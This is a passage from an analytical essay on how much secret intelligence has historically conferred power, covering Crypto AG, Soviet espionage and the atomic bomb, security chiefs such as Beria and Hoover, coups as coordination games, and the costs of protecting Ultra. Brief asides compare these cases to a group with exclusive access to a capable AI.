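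The source's main weakness was that the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. They suspected the company's ties to the West and could make their own. The Americans learned something about both second-hand, from other governments' reports of dealings with Moscow and Beijing. But the states most able to threaten the United States were also the most able to do without a Swiss supplier, so the source worked best against countries already weaker than the United States. An AI that inferred secrets from open evidence would not depend on what its targets bought, though a careful rival might still leave it less evidence.

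Dobson argues that the operation shows West Germany to have been a dominant power in signals intelligence. This is persuasive as a claim about collection, since the BND also controlled several other firms that made encryption equipment. It is much harder to name anything West Germany obtained from another state as a result. Its industry and alliances are simpler explanations for its influence in those decades. The BND withdrew in 1993, but the CIA continued alone and kept the source going far longer than Ultra had lasted. In all that time, the clearest gains were better terms and fewer surprises in particular crises. Most of these gains belong at the first level of the scale, though the Falklands may be an exception.

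### Soviet agents in Western governments

In the 1940s the Soviet Union had agents inside the governments of its main rivals. Its British agents included Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, and Kim Philby, who from 1944 headed the section of British intelligence working against the Soviet Union. The historian John Haynes explains in an interview for the Nuclear Museum that Soviet espionage in the United States was sporadic until the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1933. By the Second World War, the Soviets had sources in the State Department and the Treasury.

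Before the Yalta conference of February 1945, Stalin's agents gave him British and American papers on what each government meant to ask for. He got most of what he wanted on Poland, but he would very likely have got it without the papers, because the Soviet army already occupied the country and neither ally was willing to fight over it. He may have learned from the papers how little he needed to offer in return.

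Good information could also lead to a poor decision. In the summer of 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, went to Paris to discuss the Marshall Plan, the American offer of aid to rebuild Europe. During the talks, an intelligence report on what American and British officials had already agreed in London strengthened his suspicion that they meant to use the plan against Soviet influence. He walked out, and the Soviet government made its eastern European allies stay away. His suspicion was reasonable, but leaving made it easier for the United States to organise western Europe without Soviet interference, and some American officials had hoped the Soviet Union would refuse.

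Philby's reports were more directly useful. From 1949 he could warn of British and American attempts to land anti-communist fighters in Albania, most of whom were caught or killed. The landings were small and other people leaked their plans too, so the Albanian government would probably have survived without his warnings. As a group, these agents were among the best-placed in history, although Stalin often distrusted them. Even so, the Soviet Union gained territory in the 1940s only where its army had reached.

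### The Soviet atomic bomb

The theft of the American bomb design is the strongest case for the value of secret knowledge in peacetime, because it gave the Soviet Union know-how for a weapon that could change the balance between the two strongest states. The Soviet Union had at least four spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who passed on detailed information about the plutonium bomb. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (Moscow Times, 2019) reports that historians identified the fourth, Oscar Seborer, about seventy years later.

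Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, could not tell most of his colleagues that the stolen information existed. According to Carnegie Corporation (1995), in an account of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, he instead suggested ideas at seminars and proposed promising lines of research, and the physicists then did the work themselves. This must have taken extra time, but it also checked the stolen material and produced people who understood it. Until the summer of 1945 the political leaders saw no reason to hurry, though they were well informed about the American project. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme. The bombing had shown the most valuable fact, that such a weapon worked.

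The Soviet Union could not use a bomb design without plutonium. To make it, the country needed tons of uranium, a reactor to turn some of the uranium into plutonium, and a chemical plant to separate the plutonium out. It had very little uranium at the start. According to the New York Review of Books, it obtained more from East Germany, Czechoslovakia, and new mines in Central Asia worked by prisoners, few of whom it ever freed. Kurchatov's first experimental reactor did not run until December 1946, and the first production reactor followed in 1948. He later said that uranium Soviet troops had found in Germany in 1945 saved about a year. By that estimate, a hundred tons or so of captured ore products may have saved nearly as much time as the spies did.

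The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Historians generally credit espionage with bringing the date forward by one to two years, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*. Holloway estimated that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. Their test of a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in September 1951 supports his estimate, but they had learned a good deal from first building a copy of the American design, so their own might have come later without Fuchs's espionage. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but much of that nearly four-year gap was the CIA's mistake, so using it to measure the spies' contribution would exaggerate what they achieved.

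A weapon design did little for Libya, which lacked the other things needed to build a bomb. Around 2001 it bought the design, along with equipment for enriching uranium, from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. When Libya gave up the programme in 2003, only a few of the machines were running and it was nowhere near a bomb. The Stasi's thefts had likewise helped most where East German industry was already close to the Western level.

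How much the earlier Soviet bomb mattered depends mostly on what the United States would have done with another year or two of nuclear monopoly. It had made little use of the first four years. The most serious possibility is that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, a few months after the first Soviet test. But he had other reasons for confidence, including the communist victory in China. The earlier test shortened the American monopoly but did not give the Soviet Union a comparable advantage, since by 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had only a handful.

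## Whether people who held a state's secrets took control of it

The person who knows most about a country's political class is often the head of the police or the security service. These chiefs can learn who is plotting, who takes bribes and who is having an affair, and the leaders they serve cannot easily find out what else they know. If secret knowledge were enough to win supreme power, security chiefs should have taken it fairly often.

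### Fouché and Hoover

Joseph Fouché became France's minister of police in July 1799 and built up a large network of informers. He knew of Napoleon Bonaparte's plan to seize power that November and let it go ahead. In October 1800 his police arrested several men for plotting to kill Napoleon at the Paris opera. A supposed accomplice had informed on them, and critics soon questioned whether the plot was real. In December the police failed to detect a bomb plot that nearly killed Napoleon on his way to the opera.

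To avoid depending on Fouché, Napoleon had the Paris prefect of police and others report to him separately. He removed Fouché in 1802, brought him back in 1804, and dismissed him in 1810 for secretly sounding out Britain about peace. Fouché did lead France for about two weeks in 1815, as head of a provisional government after Waterloo. But British and Prussian armies were approaching Paris, and he used the time to arrange the return of King Louis XVIII. The king kept him as police minister until September and exiled him the next year for having voted to execute Louis XVI. The vote had been common knowledge in French politics for over twenty years, and Fouché's secrets about other people could not protect him from its consequences.

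J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until he died in 1972, under eight presidents. He kept files on politicians' private lives in his own office. Lyndon Johnson exempted him from compulsory retirement. Richard Nixon wanted him to leave in 1971, but worried that Hoover would bring others down with him. The files probably helped Hoover stay, though he also had many admirers in Congress and among the public, so firing him would have hurt a president politically even without the files.

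J. Edgar Hoover was less successful when he tried to do more than keep his post. After the Second World War he hoped to run American intelligence abroad, but Harry Truman gave that work to others. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King secret recordings of his private life, with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. FBI officials also offered such material to journalists. The blackmail failed because King refused to give in and the newspapers did not print the material.

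Compromising material, or *kompromat* in Russian, seems to work better where the state can also prosecute. David Szakonyi's *Corruption and Co-Optation in Autocracy* used financial disclosures to show that about a quarter of the members of the Duma, Russia's lower house, had hidden substantial wealth. Opposition members who had done so voted more readily for the government's agenda than those who had not. Blackmail could explain this pattern, but so could a friendlier exchange of votes for protection, and there is little evidence that these members feared prosecution.

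According to *Police vs. Party?* (Cașu, 2022), the political police in Soviet Moldavia used kompromat and inside information to control the local Communist Party between 1944 and 1952, although the party was supposed to control the police. But the police served a much more powerful government in Moscow, so the case gives little evidence of whether they could have ruled without Stalin's support.

### Beria's arrest

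Lavrentiy Beria tried to rise to power after Stalin died in March 1953. He had run Stalin's security police from 1938 to 1945, and he now took control of it again and placed followers in important posts. In a 1954 study, the CIA judged that he had appeared to be moving to the front of the race for the leadership. His colleagues arrested him on 26 June 1953 and had him shot that December.

In *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* (2022), Joseph Torigian finds that Beria had few real policy differences with his colleagues in these months and tried hard to please them. For example, he released the foreign minister's wife from prison the day after Stalin's funeral. But he had archives that could incriminate almost anyone who had served under Stalin, and he could use the police to spy on the party. Torigian counts fear of this material among the most decisive reasons the others united against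 Beria. The premier, Georgy Malenkov, complained in notes for the meeting where they arrested Beria that "comrades are unsure of who is listening to whom."

Beria may never have meant to use the files. When someone gave his office a memo accusing Malenkov of plagiarising a speech, he reportedly ignored it, but the memo reached Malenkov anyway. Malenkov and Nikita Khrushchev, the party secretary, avoided talking at Malenkov's home because they feared hidden microphones, and later learned that there were none. Beria's colleagues could not safely assume that he would not use so much material. A group with exclusive access to a very capable AI might frighten its partners in the same way, whatever the group intended.

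Leverage of this kind works best on one person at a time. Suppose a security chief can ruin any one of nine colleagues, but most of them acting together can have him arrested. Each is safer obeying him as long as the others do, but obeying becomes more dangerous than acting once each expects the rest to act. Khrushchev's account of the plot against Beria fits this well. He went to see Kliment Voroshilov, heard him loudly praise Beria, and left without revealing his purpose. Lazar Kaganovich first asked who else was in favour, though he later denied asking, and agreed when Khrushchev told him that he had a majority.

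The conspirators also needed force. Time's *Khrushchev*, which reports Khrushchev's memoirs, quotes his fear that Beria could order the guards in the next room to arrest them all. They brought in army officers, although one marshal refused to help before others agreed. Officers normally handed in their weapons at the Kremlin, so the defence minister arranged for these to keep theirs. In the meeting, Malenkov pressed a hidden button and Marshal Zhukov came in with the others. Beria, the best-informed man in the country, had apparently not suspected what his closest colleagues were planning, and his police could not help him once the army had him in a bunker.

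Witnesses disagree about who led the plot against Beria. Malenkov's assistant claimed that Malenkov had forced Khrushchev to take part, and that Khrushchev had tried to warn Beria. Fear of Beria's files is also hard to separate from fear of his police, since he could have had people shot without any evidence against them. Some army officers hated him for older reasons. In all the accounts, Beria's information did not protect him from people with guns who would obey someone else.

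Taking over his police did not guarantee success either. Time's *Purge of the Purger* reports that a contemporary British intelligence appraisal concluded that the police apparatus had survived the destruction of its earlier chiefs and was now in Malenkov's hands. Even if the appraisal was right, Khrushchev outmanoeuvred Malenkov, who lost the premiership in 1955.

### The Stasi in 1989

The Stasi's industrial spying had helped East German factories keep up, but the agency spent far more effort spying on East Germans. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of some 16 million people. That June it counted about 160 opposition groups with roughly 2,500 active members. At the end of August its head, Erich Mielke, asked his officers whether an uprising like the one of June 1953 was about to break out, and one assured him that it was not.

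On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen ready, but no clear order to attack came from Berlin, and local commanders let the march go ahead. Soviet troops, who had crushed the 1953 uprising with tanks, stayed in their barracks. A month later, after a muddled announcement about travel rules, crowds gathered at the crossings in the Berlin Wall. Harald Jäger, the Stasi lieutenant colonel in charge at Bornholmer Strasse, could not get usable instructions from his superiors and opened the gate.

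The files identified committed opponents, but most of the marchers were not committed opponents in June. Many would not have known whether they would march, because it depended on how many others did, so no informant could have reported it. More importantly, a warning of each march would not have stopped it unless somebody was willing to give the order to shoot and others were willing to obey. Rulers have always needed such people, though machines that could replace them would change this.

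### Coups as coordination

The soldiers in Leipzig, like Khrushchev's colleagues, had to guess what others would do. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that such guesses decide most military coups. He collected data on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing participants in attempts in Ghana.

Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what they expect the others to do. Older views treat it as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election, which the side with more support wins. An officer who joins the losing side may go to prison or die, and if the army splits evenly, the country may fall into civil war. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh described officers who backed the side they thought was starting to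 win, even though they preferred the other.

An officer's expectation about who will win a coup can outweigh his preference between the sides. Suppose he values winning with the side he prefers at 10, winning with the other side at 6, and being on the losing side at −20. He thinks the coup has a chance *p* of success, whatever he does. If he prefers the government, supporting it is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* to him, and joining the coup is worth 6*p* − 20(1 − *p*), so he joins if *p* is above 30/56, or about 54%. If he prefers the plotters, he joins if *p* is above 26/56, or about 46%. His preference changes his choice only if he thinks the coup's chance of success is between those two figures.

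Plotters who understand this try to look as if they have already won. They seize the main radio station and announce that the whole army is with them, and the announcement may make it true. Generals can do this more convincingly than captains. Singh found that coups succeeded more often when senior officers led them, and in countries where earlier coups had succeeded. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts 238 successes among Singh's 471 attempts. Position had a similar effect in the paper's own newer data, where officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts between 1950 and 2017, and other officers in 29%.

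However, senior officers also command more troops. Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, points out that Singh's statistical case rests on only two patterns, the plotters' rank and the record of past coups, and that the first could reflect greater force. This is a serious problem because the battle theory also predicts that generals will win more often. The interviews support Singh's explanation, but an officer who joined the winners might well prefer to remember that decision as prudence. Both explanations are probably partly right, since commanding more troops gives others a good reason to expect you to win.

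Loyalty can also matter more than Singh allows. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that failed even though the plotters controlled the messages that went out, because mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes a revolt in Tokyo in February 1936. Rebel officers held much of the city centre and some generals were inclined to support them, until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Soldiers regarded him as divine, so his order was decisive. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh could reply that the plotters in these cases failed to convince others that they would win, but his theory becomes hard to test if he can explain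 every failure that way.

Whether troops, loyalty or shared expectations decide a coup, secrets do not directly provide any of them. Plotters can use secrets to choose whom to approach, or to frighten a particular general into not intervening. But even if plotters know that most officers privately dislike the president, those officers will not join until each believes the others will too.

Vladimir Kryuchkov, the chairman of the KGB, helped organise the Soviet coup of August 1991. His agency had listened in on Boris Yeltsin and many other politicians. In Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, the plotters had much more force than Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's supporters spread the claim that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. Although Kryuchkov had spent years collecting secrets about his opponents, he could not be sure of his own men. The plotters became almost certain that their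 troops would disobey, and called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment.

Secret knowledge is probably more useful for stopping a coup than for carrying one out. A government that learns of a plot early can arrest a few people before anyone else has to choose a side. Singh's data cannot measure this because Singh's definition, as quoted in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016), leaves out conspiracies that never led to open action, including every plot that the police broke up in time. An incumbent who already controls the army and the police may therefore gain much more from good information than these cases suggest.

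### Andropov and Putin

Two heads of security services went on to lead their countries. One was Yuri Andropov, who chaired the KGB from 1967 to 1982 and became leader of the Soviet Union when Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982. Early that year, the KGB had investigated friends of Brezhnev's daughter for corruption. News of the investigation spread around Moscow and embarrassed Brezhnev's circle, including Konstantin Chernenko, Andropov's main rival. This may have helped Andropov, but it did not ruin Chernenko, who succeeded Andropov fifteen months after Brezhnev's death.

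Andropov had other advantages. He had been a full member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, since 1973, and the defence minister supported him. The party's chief ideologist, Mikhail Suslov, died in January 1982, and in May Andropov left the KGB to take his place among the secretaries of the Central Committee, who ran the party organisation. If Suslov had outlived Brezhnev, Andropov would have had to compete for the leadership from the KGB, and his chances would have been much poorer.

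Vladimir Putin ran the FSB, the KGB's main successor inside Russia, for only about a year. In 1999 the prosecutor general, Yuri Skuratov, was investigating corruption around President Yeltsin when state television showed a video of a man who looked like Skuratov in bed with two women. Putin said at a press conference that the man was Skuratov. According to the New Statesman (2017), the investigation ended with Skuratov's resignation. The video helped Putin's career by making him useful to Yeltsin, who had the power to promote him.

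Yeltsin made Vladimir Putin prime minister in August 1999. The two previous prime ministers, Yevgeny Primakov and Sergei Stepashin, had also run intelligence or security services, and Yeltsin had dismissed them both. A background in secret work evidently made a man a plausible successor but didn't guarantee him the presidency. Putin then became popular by waging war in Chechnya. Yeltsin resigned on the last day of the year, which made Putin acting president three months before an election. Putin's office, Yeltsin's support and good timing explain most of his rise, and his later control of the country depended a good deal on the former colleagues he placed in important posts.

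### What a few careers can establish

These famous cases are a poor sample, so it helps a little to count everyone who held the same post. Seven men chaired the KGB between its founding in 1954 and the coup of 1991, and only Andropov went on to lead the country. By contrast, all five party leaders after Stalin were secretaries of the Central Committee when they took over. Influence over party appointments was clearly a better way to become leader than control of the files. One in seven is still a high rate compared with most jobs, but the KGB also gave its chairman troops, a large staff and regular access to the leaders, so we can't tell from this count how much his information helped and how much the rest of his office did.

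The failures are also better documented than the successes. Beria's fall left trial records and memoirs, but a politician who changes his vote because of a compromising photograph has every reason to keep that secret. Historians may therefore underestimate how much influence such files gave people like Hoover, though they are much less likely to have overlooked a security chief who used such files to take over a country.

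## What it cost to protect a source and how opponents adapted

Hoover had influence partly because politicians knew he kept files on them. Codebreakers, by contrast, need secrecy, because an enemy who learns of a cipher break can change the cipher. Governments have therefore hidden their best sources from most of the people who could have used them, and sometimes let targets escape. The models of restraint described earlier account for these escapes, but secrecy also made the knowledge less useful to the people who did receive it.

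### Who could see Ultra

*US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a report by USCIB, the board that oversaw American codebreaking after the war, describes the rules Britain and the United States shared by 1944. Ultra normally went no lower than the headquarters of an army, a force that could exceed 100,000 men. There the commander and a few senior staff officers could read it, after signing a form about the penalties for talking. Small liaison units with their own ciphers delivered the messages. The rules discouraged commanders from moving anyone who knew Ultra well to a post where the enemy might capture them.

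The US Navy told fewer people about Ultra than the British did, according to Knowles's talk in Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles's *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (1977). At naval headquarters only Knowles, his deputy and one enlisted man handled Ultra, and perhaps six senior officers knew that it existed. Commanders at sea received U-boat positions as estimates, supposedly based on radio direction-finding. This secrecy may have made it safer for the Americans to use decrypts more boldly than the British did.

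Hiding the source also made people less willing to believe the reports. As Ratcliff explains in *Delusions of Intelligence*, the British often attributed decrypts to an imaginary agent in German headquarters, codenamed Boniface. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, recalled that some readers guessed the real source and sometimes used the reports carelessly. Others threw them away as "the worthless product of untrustworthy scoundrels."

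The French First Army, which did not have Ultra, had a similar problem while fighting under an American army group that did late in the war. For about six months the French protested at American estimates that the Germans facing them were a quarter as strong as they were, because they believed the Germans were four times as strong. The Americans could not explain how they knew. A group that kept an AI secret would likewise have to give many of its subordinates conclusions without reasons.

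Secrecy also slowed delivery. A review of American Ultra officers' experiences, in the NSA's files, criticised a rule that armies in the field must receive Ultra by one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is used only once. A team with a cipher machine could handle at least three times as many messages. As a result, service was slowest for the forward headquarters, where speed mattered most.

The most damaging case may have come before the United States entered the war. A congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor, quoted by USCIB, concluded that officials had treated keeping their success in reading Japanese codes secret as more important than what the messages contained. Many people who made policy on Japan never saw the most relevant information.

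### Cover stories and missed attacks

According to the wartime regulations, "Momentary tactical advantage is not sufficient ground for taking any risk" of exposing Ultra. Nobody could attack a specific target known from a decrypt until a reconnaissance aircraft or patrol had also gone to look for it. Written orders could not give the exact time or place of an enemy operation.

Protecting a source sometimes required little sacrifice. One morning a decrypt placed a large number of German vehicles in woods near Marburg. An American air command sent a pilot to search an area that included the woods. He reported the vehicles, and fighter-bombers claimed more than 400 of them by the end of the day. In March 1945 the Americans learned that two factories made all the medium howitzer shells for Germany's western front. They destroyed both within hours, and bombed at least two similar targets nearby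 as cover. The extra bombing may have killed people whose workplaces would otherwise have been left alone.

The British also spread a rumour that they had a radar able to detect U-boats at very long range, and Bletchley Park sometimes told the Admiralty to credit air reconnaissance in statements to the press. Attacks that commanders cancelled are much harder to find, and Oehlen knows of no systematic account of them. He quotes a 1944 suggestion by the head of the British navy to suspend operations against U-boats after a run of successes. He also quotes the historian Ralph Bennett, who had worked at Bletchley Park and guessed that security explains why the Allies did not sink more Axis tankers in the Mediterranean. If Oehlen's estimates are right, at most 16% of the ships that decrypts could have saved in the Atlantic were lost because of caution. American Ultra officers in Europe admitted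 that commanders often found the temptation to break the rules nearly irresistible, so commanders probably showed less restraint than the regulations required.

A popular story makes the sacrifices for secrecy look far greater than they were. On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers killed more than 500 people in Coventry. According to the story, Churchill knew the target and let the city burn so that Germany would not suspect its ciphers had been broken. McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces the story to three books, starting with *The Ultra Secret* by the former air force officer F. W. Winterbotham.

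Historians reject the story that Churchill let Coventry burn rather than reveal what he knew from decrypts. The decrypts gave no indication of the target, according to the International Churchill Society's *Did Churchill let Coventry burn rather than reveal his knowledge*, and most intelligence pointed to London, the Thames Valley or the coast of Kent or Essex. Churchill cancelled a trip to the country on the afternoon of the raid because he expected it to hit London. The Week's *History detective* also rejects the story, although its writer had heard it from people at the top of the intelligence establishment.

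### Two secrets that governments chose to use

In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war, and offering to support Mexico in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British naval codebreakers read part of it within a day. Showing it to the Americans might bring them into the war, but it could also reveal that Britain was reading German codes. Worse, it could reveal to the Americans that Britain was tapping their diplomatic cable, which had carried the telegram.

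Reginald Hall, the head of British naval intelligence, waited before sharing the message. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded it to Mexico City by commercial telegraph, and a British agent obtained that copy from the Mexican telegraph office. The copy's date and heading differed from the original's, so the British could pretend that somebody had stolen it in Mexico. It also used an older code that they could read more completely. They gave the text to the American ambassador on 23 February, more than five weeks after first reading part of it. American newspapers printed it on 1 March, and Zimmermann admitted two days later that it was genuine.

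The United States declared war on 6 April. German submarines were already sinking American ships, so the country might well have gone to war without the telegram. But if the telegram did matter, it brought Britain an ally with far more men and money, a bigger gain than most secrets bring. Its effect depended on publishing the content while hiding the source.

The American attack on Admiral Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's main fleet, offered a smaller gain. In April 1943 codebreakers read the timetable for his visit to bases near the island of Bougainville. On 18 April American fighters flew hundreds of miles to meet his aircraft and shot it down. Japan could easily have asked how the Americans knew where to find him. The Americans prepared a story that Australian coastwatchers had seen him leave, and flew more patrols over the area so that the first flight would look routine.

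A raid like this with a 10% chance of exposing the source is worthwhile only if the target is worth more than a tenth of what the source would otherwise achieve in the rest of the war. American decrypts had made the ambush at Midway possible and were guiding submarines to Japanese merchant ships. Yamamoto was an able and popular commander, but Japan's strategy did not change much after his death. The Japanese navy kept using the same kind of code, so the Americans did not lose their source, but the raid still looks like a poor bet unless the risk was very small.

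### Evidence that could not go to court

From 1943, American codebreakers worked on telegrams between Moscow and its agents abroad, in a project later called Venona. The Soviet Union had encrypted the telegrams with one-time pads, which nobody can break if each page is used only once. But in 1942 the manufacturers had printed some pages twice. By comparing messages that used the same page, the codebreakers could cancel out the key and slowly recover the text. Venona led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, Donald Maclean and Julius Rosenberg, among others.

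The American government would not use the decrypts in court, because a trial could have revealed the source. They were also weak evidence, full of gaps and cover names. Prosecutors needed a confession, as with Fuchs, or a witness, as with Rosenberg. Theodore Hall, another physicist who had spied at Los Alamos, denied everything when the FBI questioned him in 1951. The government had little other evidence against him, and he never stood trial.

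The project stayed secret until 1995, although Soviet intelligence knew about it by the end of the 1940s. William Weisband, a Soviet agent who worked with the codebreakers as a linguist, had probably revealed it by 1948, and Philby learned of it in 1949. Weisband spent a year in prison for ignoring a grand jury summons, but the government never charged him with espionage. The secrecy kept the evidence from American courts, historians and the public for decades.

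### When opponents change their ciphers

During 1948 the Soviet Union replaced nearly all the high-level ciphers that the United States and Britain were reading, and moved many messages from radio to cable. Weisband's warnings are the most likely reason. Venona survived because it relied on telegrams that the Americans had already collected, which new ciphers could not protect.

Governments have also exposed their own sources to justify a policy. In 1927 British ministers read Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to explain why they were breaking off relations. The Soviet Union then adopted one-time pads for its diplomatic messages, and Britain could no longer read them. In April 1986 President Reagan defended the American air strike on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and the Libyan mission in East Berlin. Libya used Crypto AG's machines and now had good reason to suspect them.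 So did Iran, which arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months. But the suspicions remained unproven, and the company kept selling machines to other governments.

Sometimes an opponent shuts out codebreakers without knowing they were there. In early 1942 Germany gave its Atlantic U-boats their own cipher and a machine with a fourth rotor. Beesly and colleagues explain that Germany did this because radio traffic had grown too heavy for the existing ciphers, although fear of a leak led to other precautions around the same time. The Allies could not read the new cipher for ten months, until shortly after British sailors, two of whom drowned, took codebooks from a sinking U-boat.

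The rise in sinkings during those months is poor evidence of what the decrypts had been worth, because the United States had just entered the war. The share of North Atlantic convoys that U-boats found is a better measure. It was 4% in the summer of 1941, when the British read messages at once, and 18% in the rest of that year, when they read them after short delays. In the second half of 1942, without decrypts, it was 34%, though there were only slightly more U-boats on the convoy routes than a year earlier. The loss of decrypts may not explain the whole increase, because by then Germany was reading many of the convoys' own orders.

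### When opponents respond to their losses

An opponent can also remove an advantage by countering its effects. With the help of shipping decrypts, the British had been sinking up to half of the supply ships sailing to Rommel. Germany could see from its losses alone that it needed to act, and late in 1941 its reinforcements in the Mediterranean made the decrypts worthless. A state that kept losing to a rival with a secret AI could likewise move its forces, spend more on defence or look for allies without learning why it was losing.

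Late in the war, changes in how U-boats operated had a similar effect. From the second half of 1944 they increasingly worked alone instead of in packs directed by radio from headquarters, and used a breathing tube, the schnorkel, to stay submerged. They sent far fewer messages, and Beesly recalled that information from decrypts and aircraft fell alarmingly. He thought the result would have been very serious if Germany had got its new U-boat types into service in time.

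### When both sides read each other's messages

The British advantage in the desert was also less exclusive than it appeared. Hinsley describes how, from January to June 1942, the Germans read the cipher of Colonel Bonner Fellers, the American military attaché in Cairo, who had good access to British headquarters and reported in detail on British forces and plans. Italian agents had copied the cipher from the American embassy in Rome. With this help Rommel surprised the British in January and beat them at Gazala that spring. Decrypted German messages then led the British to the leak, and the Americans changed the cipher in late June. That same month the British began reading both of the main German army keys in Africa with a delay of about a day. The advantage in secret information thus passed from the Germans to the British within weeks, shortly before Rommel's advance stopped at Alamein.

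At sea, both sides had such an advantage at the same time. In February 1943 German codebreakers found the position of convoy ON 166, and the U-boats formed a long line to meet it. The British decrypted the order on the 19th and turned the convoy south. That day the Germans decrypted a newer position and sent four more U-boats to form a second line. The British read this order too, but a day too late. Over six days U-boats sank 15 of the convoy's ships, and the escorts sank two U-boats.

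After the battle, the American naval codebreakers of OP-20-G suspected that Germany was reading the convoy cipher. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, OP-20-G's own history, shows how secrecy within the navy delayed the proof. The codebreakers did not have the Allied messages, so they could not compare them with the German ones. In May they decrypted a message telling U-boats where convoy HX 237 had been on the evening of the 6th. Once they were allowed into the convoy files, they found an escort's report that gave almost the same time and speed, and a position within two nautical miles of the German one. The Allies replaced the cipher on 10 June, more than three months after the codebreakers' first warning.

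The German navy had its own rules for protecting this source. It distributed only 22 copies of its weekly codebreaking bulletin and kept three in reserve. Anyone sending an urgent message based on decrypts had to paraphrase them and hide where they came from. OP-20-G thought it might never have proved the leak if the Germans had followed those rules more carefully.

### How long sources lasted

The dates below are approximate, and several of the sources had gaps.

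| Source | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet diplomatic ciphers, read by Britain | Early 1920s to 1927 | British ministers quoted the messages in Parliament |
| Japanese diplomatic codes, read by Yardley's bureau | 1920 to 1929 | The United States closed the bureau |
| Main German air force key | 1940 to 1945 | Germany's defeat |
| Atlantic U-boat cipher, first break | 9 months, to February 1942 | Germany introduced a new cipher |
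| Atlantic U-boat cipher, second break | 29 months, to May 1945 | Germany's defeat |
| American attaché's cipher in Cairo, read by Germany | 6 months, to June 1942 | The British found the leak through decrypts |
| Allied convoy cipher, read by Germany | 16 months, to June 1943 | The Allies found the leak through decrypts |
| High-level Soviet ciphers after the war | About 2 years, to 1948 | The Soviet Union changed them, probably after a spy's warning |
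| Venona | 1946 to 1980, on messages from the 1940s | The United States ended the project |
| Crypto AG machines | 1970 to 2018 | The CIA sold the company |

The two sources that lasted for decades either worked on old messages or were used mostly against weaker states. Every source that gave current information about a strong opponent lasted less than ten years. Those in use during the Second World War lasted between six months and five years, and the longest ended only because the war did. The list contains only sources that later became public, so it may leave out some that lasted longer.

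In the cases where an opponent discovered that its code had been broken, it found out from a public statement, a spy or its own codebreaking. Germany did not learn of the Enigma break in any of these ways.

### Why Germany kept trusting Enigma

German experts judged Enigma's security mainly by its number of possible settings, which Rohwer put at about 160 trillion for the naval version, far too many to try one at a time. The Allies instead guessed part of a message, such as the standard opening of a weather report, and used machines to rule out every setting that could not have turned the guess into the intercepted letters. Napoleon vs Wellington's *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020), a blog essay, adds that German investigators tested Enigma under artificial conditions and never on real radio traffic, so they missed weaknesses that came from how operators used it.

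The losses also had other believable explanations, and Allied cover stories worked well because they exaggerated real abilities. According to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, wrote in his war diary that the enemy seemed to learn their positions mainly from airborne radar. This was partly true. The Allies had introduced radar on a shorter wavelength that German warning receivers could not detect, and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence* describes Germany's long and unsuccessful search for the cause.

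Germany also read too little of the Allies' most secret traffic to discover that Enigma had been broken. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security*, a review of Ratcliff's book, reports that German codebreakers thought the best Allied cipher machines unbreakable and made little effort to attack them. The Allies sent Ultra only in ciphers of that quality. As late as 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of German naval codebreaking, argued that his service would have seen signs of an Enigma break in the Allied messages it read, but the Allies had kept those signs out of the messages it could read.

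Dönitz was never fully convinced that his ciphers were secure. When he learned in the 1970s that the Allies had read them, he said, "I have been afraid of this time and again." His records might have settled the question. By Oehlen's figures, U-boats that had recently reported their positions sank about three ships in an average month, when they would have sunk roughly 14 without the decrypts. A staff officer who compared them with U-boats that had kept silent could have noticed the difference within a few months, though he might have blamed direction-finding or supposed that many of the U-boats that reported were on their way home.

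If the Germans had accepted that Enigma was broken, they would have had to replace tens of thousands of machines in the middle of a war. But Dönitz could protect his U-boats without accepting this. Late in the war, while his experts were still assuring him that the ciphers were safe, he began giving individual U-boats their own ciphers. The Allies could not break these quickly enough for the messages to be useful.

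## Accurate warnings that leaders did not act on

Dönitz had only suspicions to go on. Other leaders have had far better evidence of a danger and still done little about it.

### The chain of uptake

Uptake is a chain of five steps, and an answer achieves nothing if any of them fails.

1. **The answer arrives in time.** In 1973 Israel's best agent in Egypt gave a firm warning of war about ten hours before the attack. The army needed at least two days to call up its reserves.
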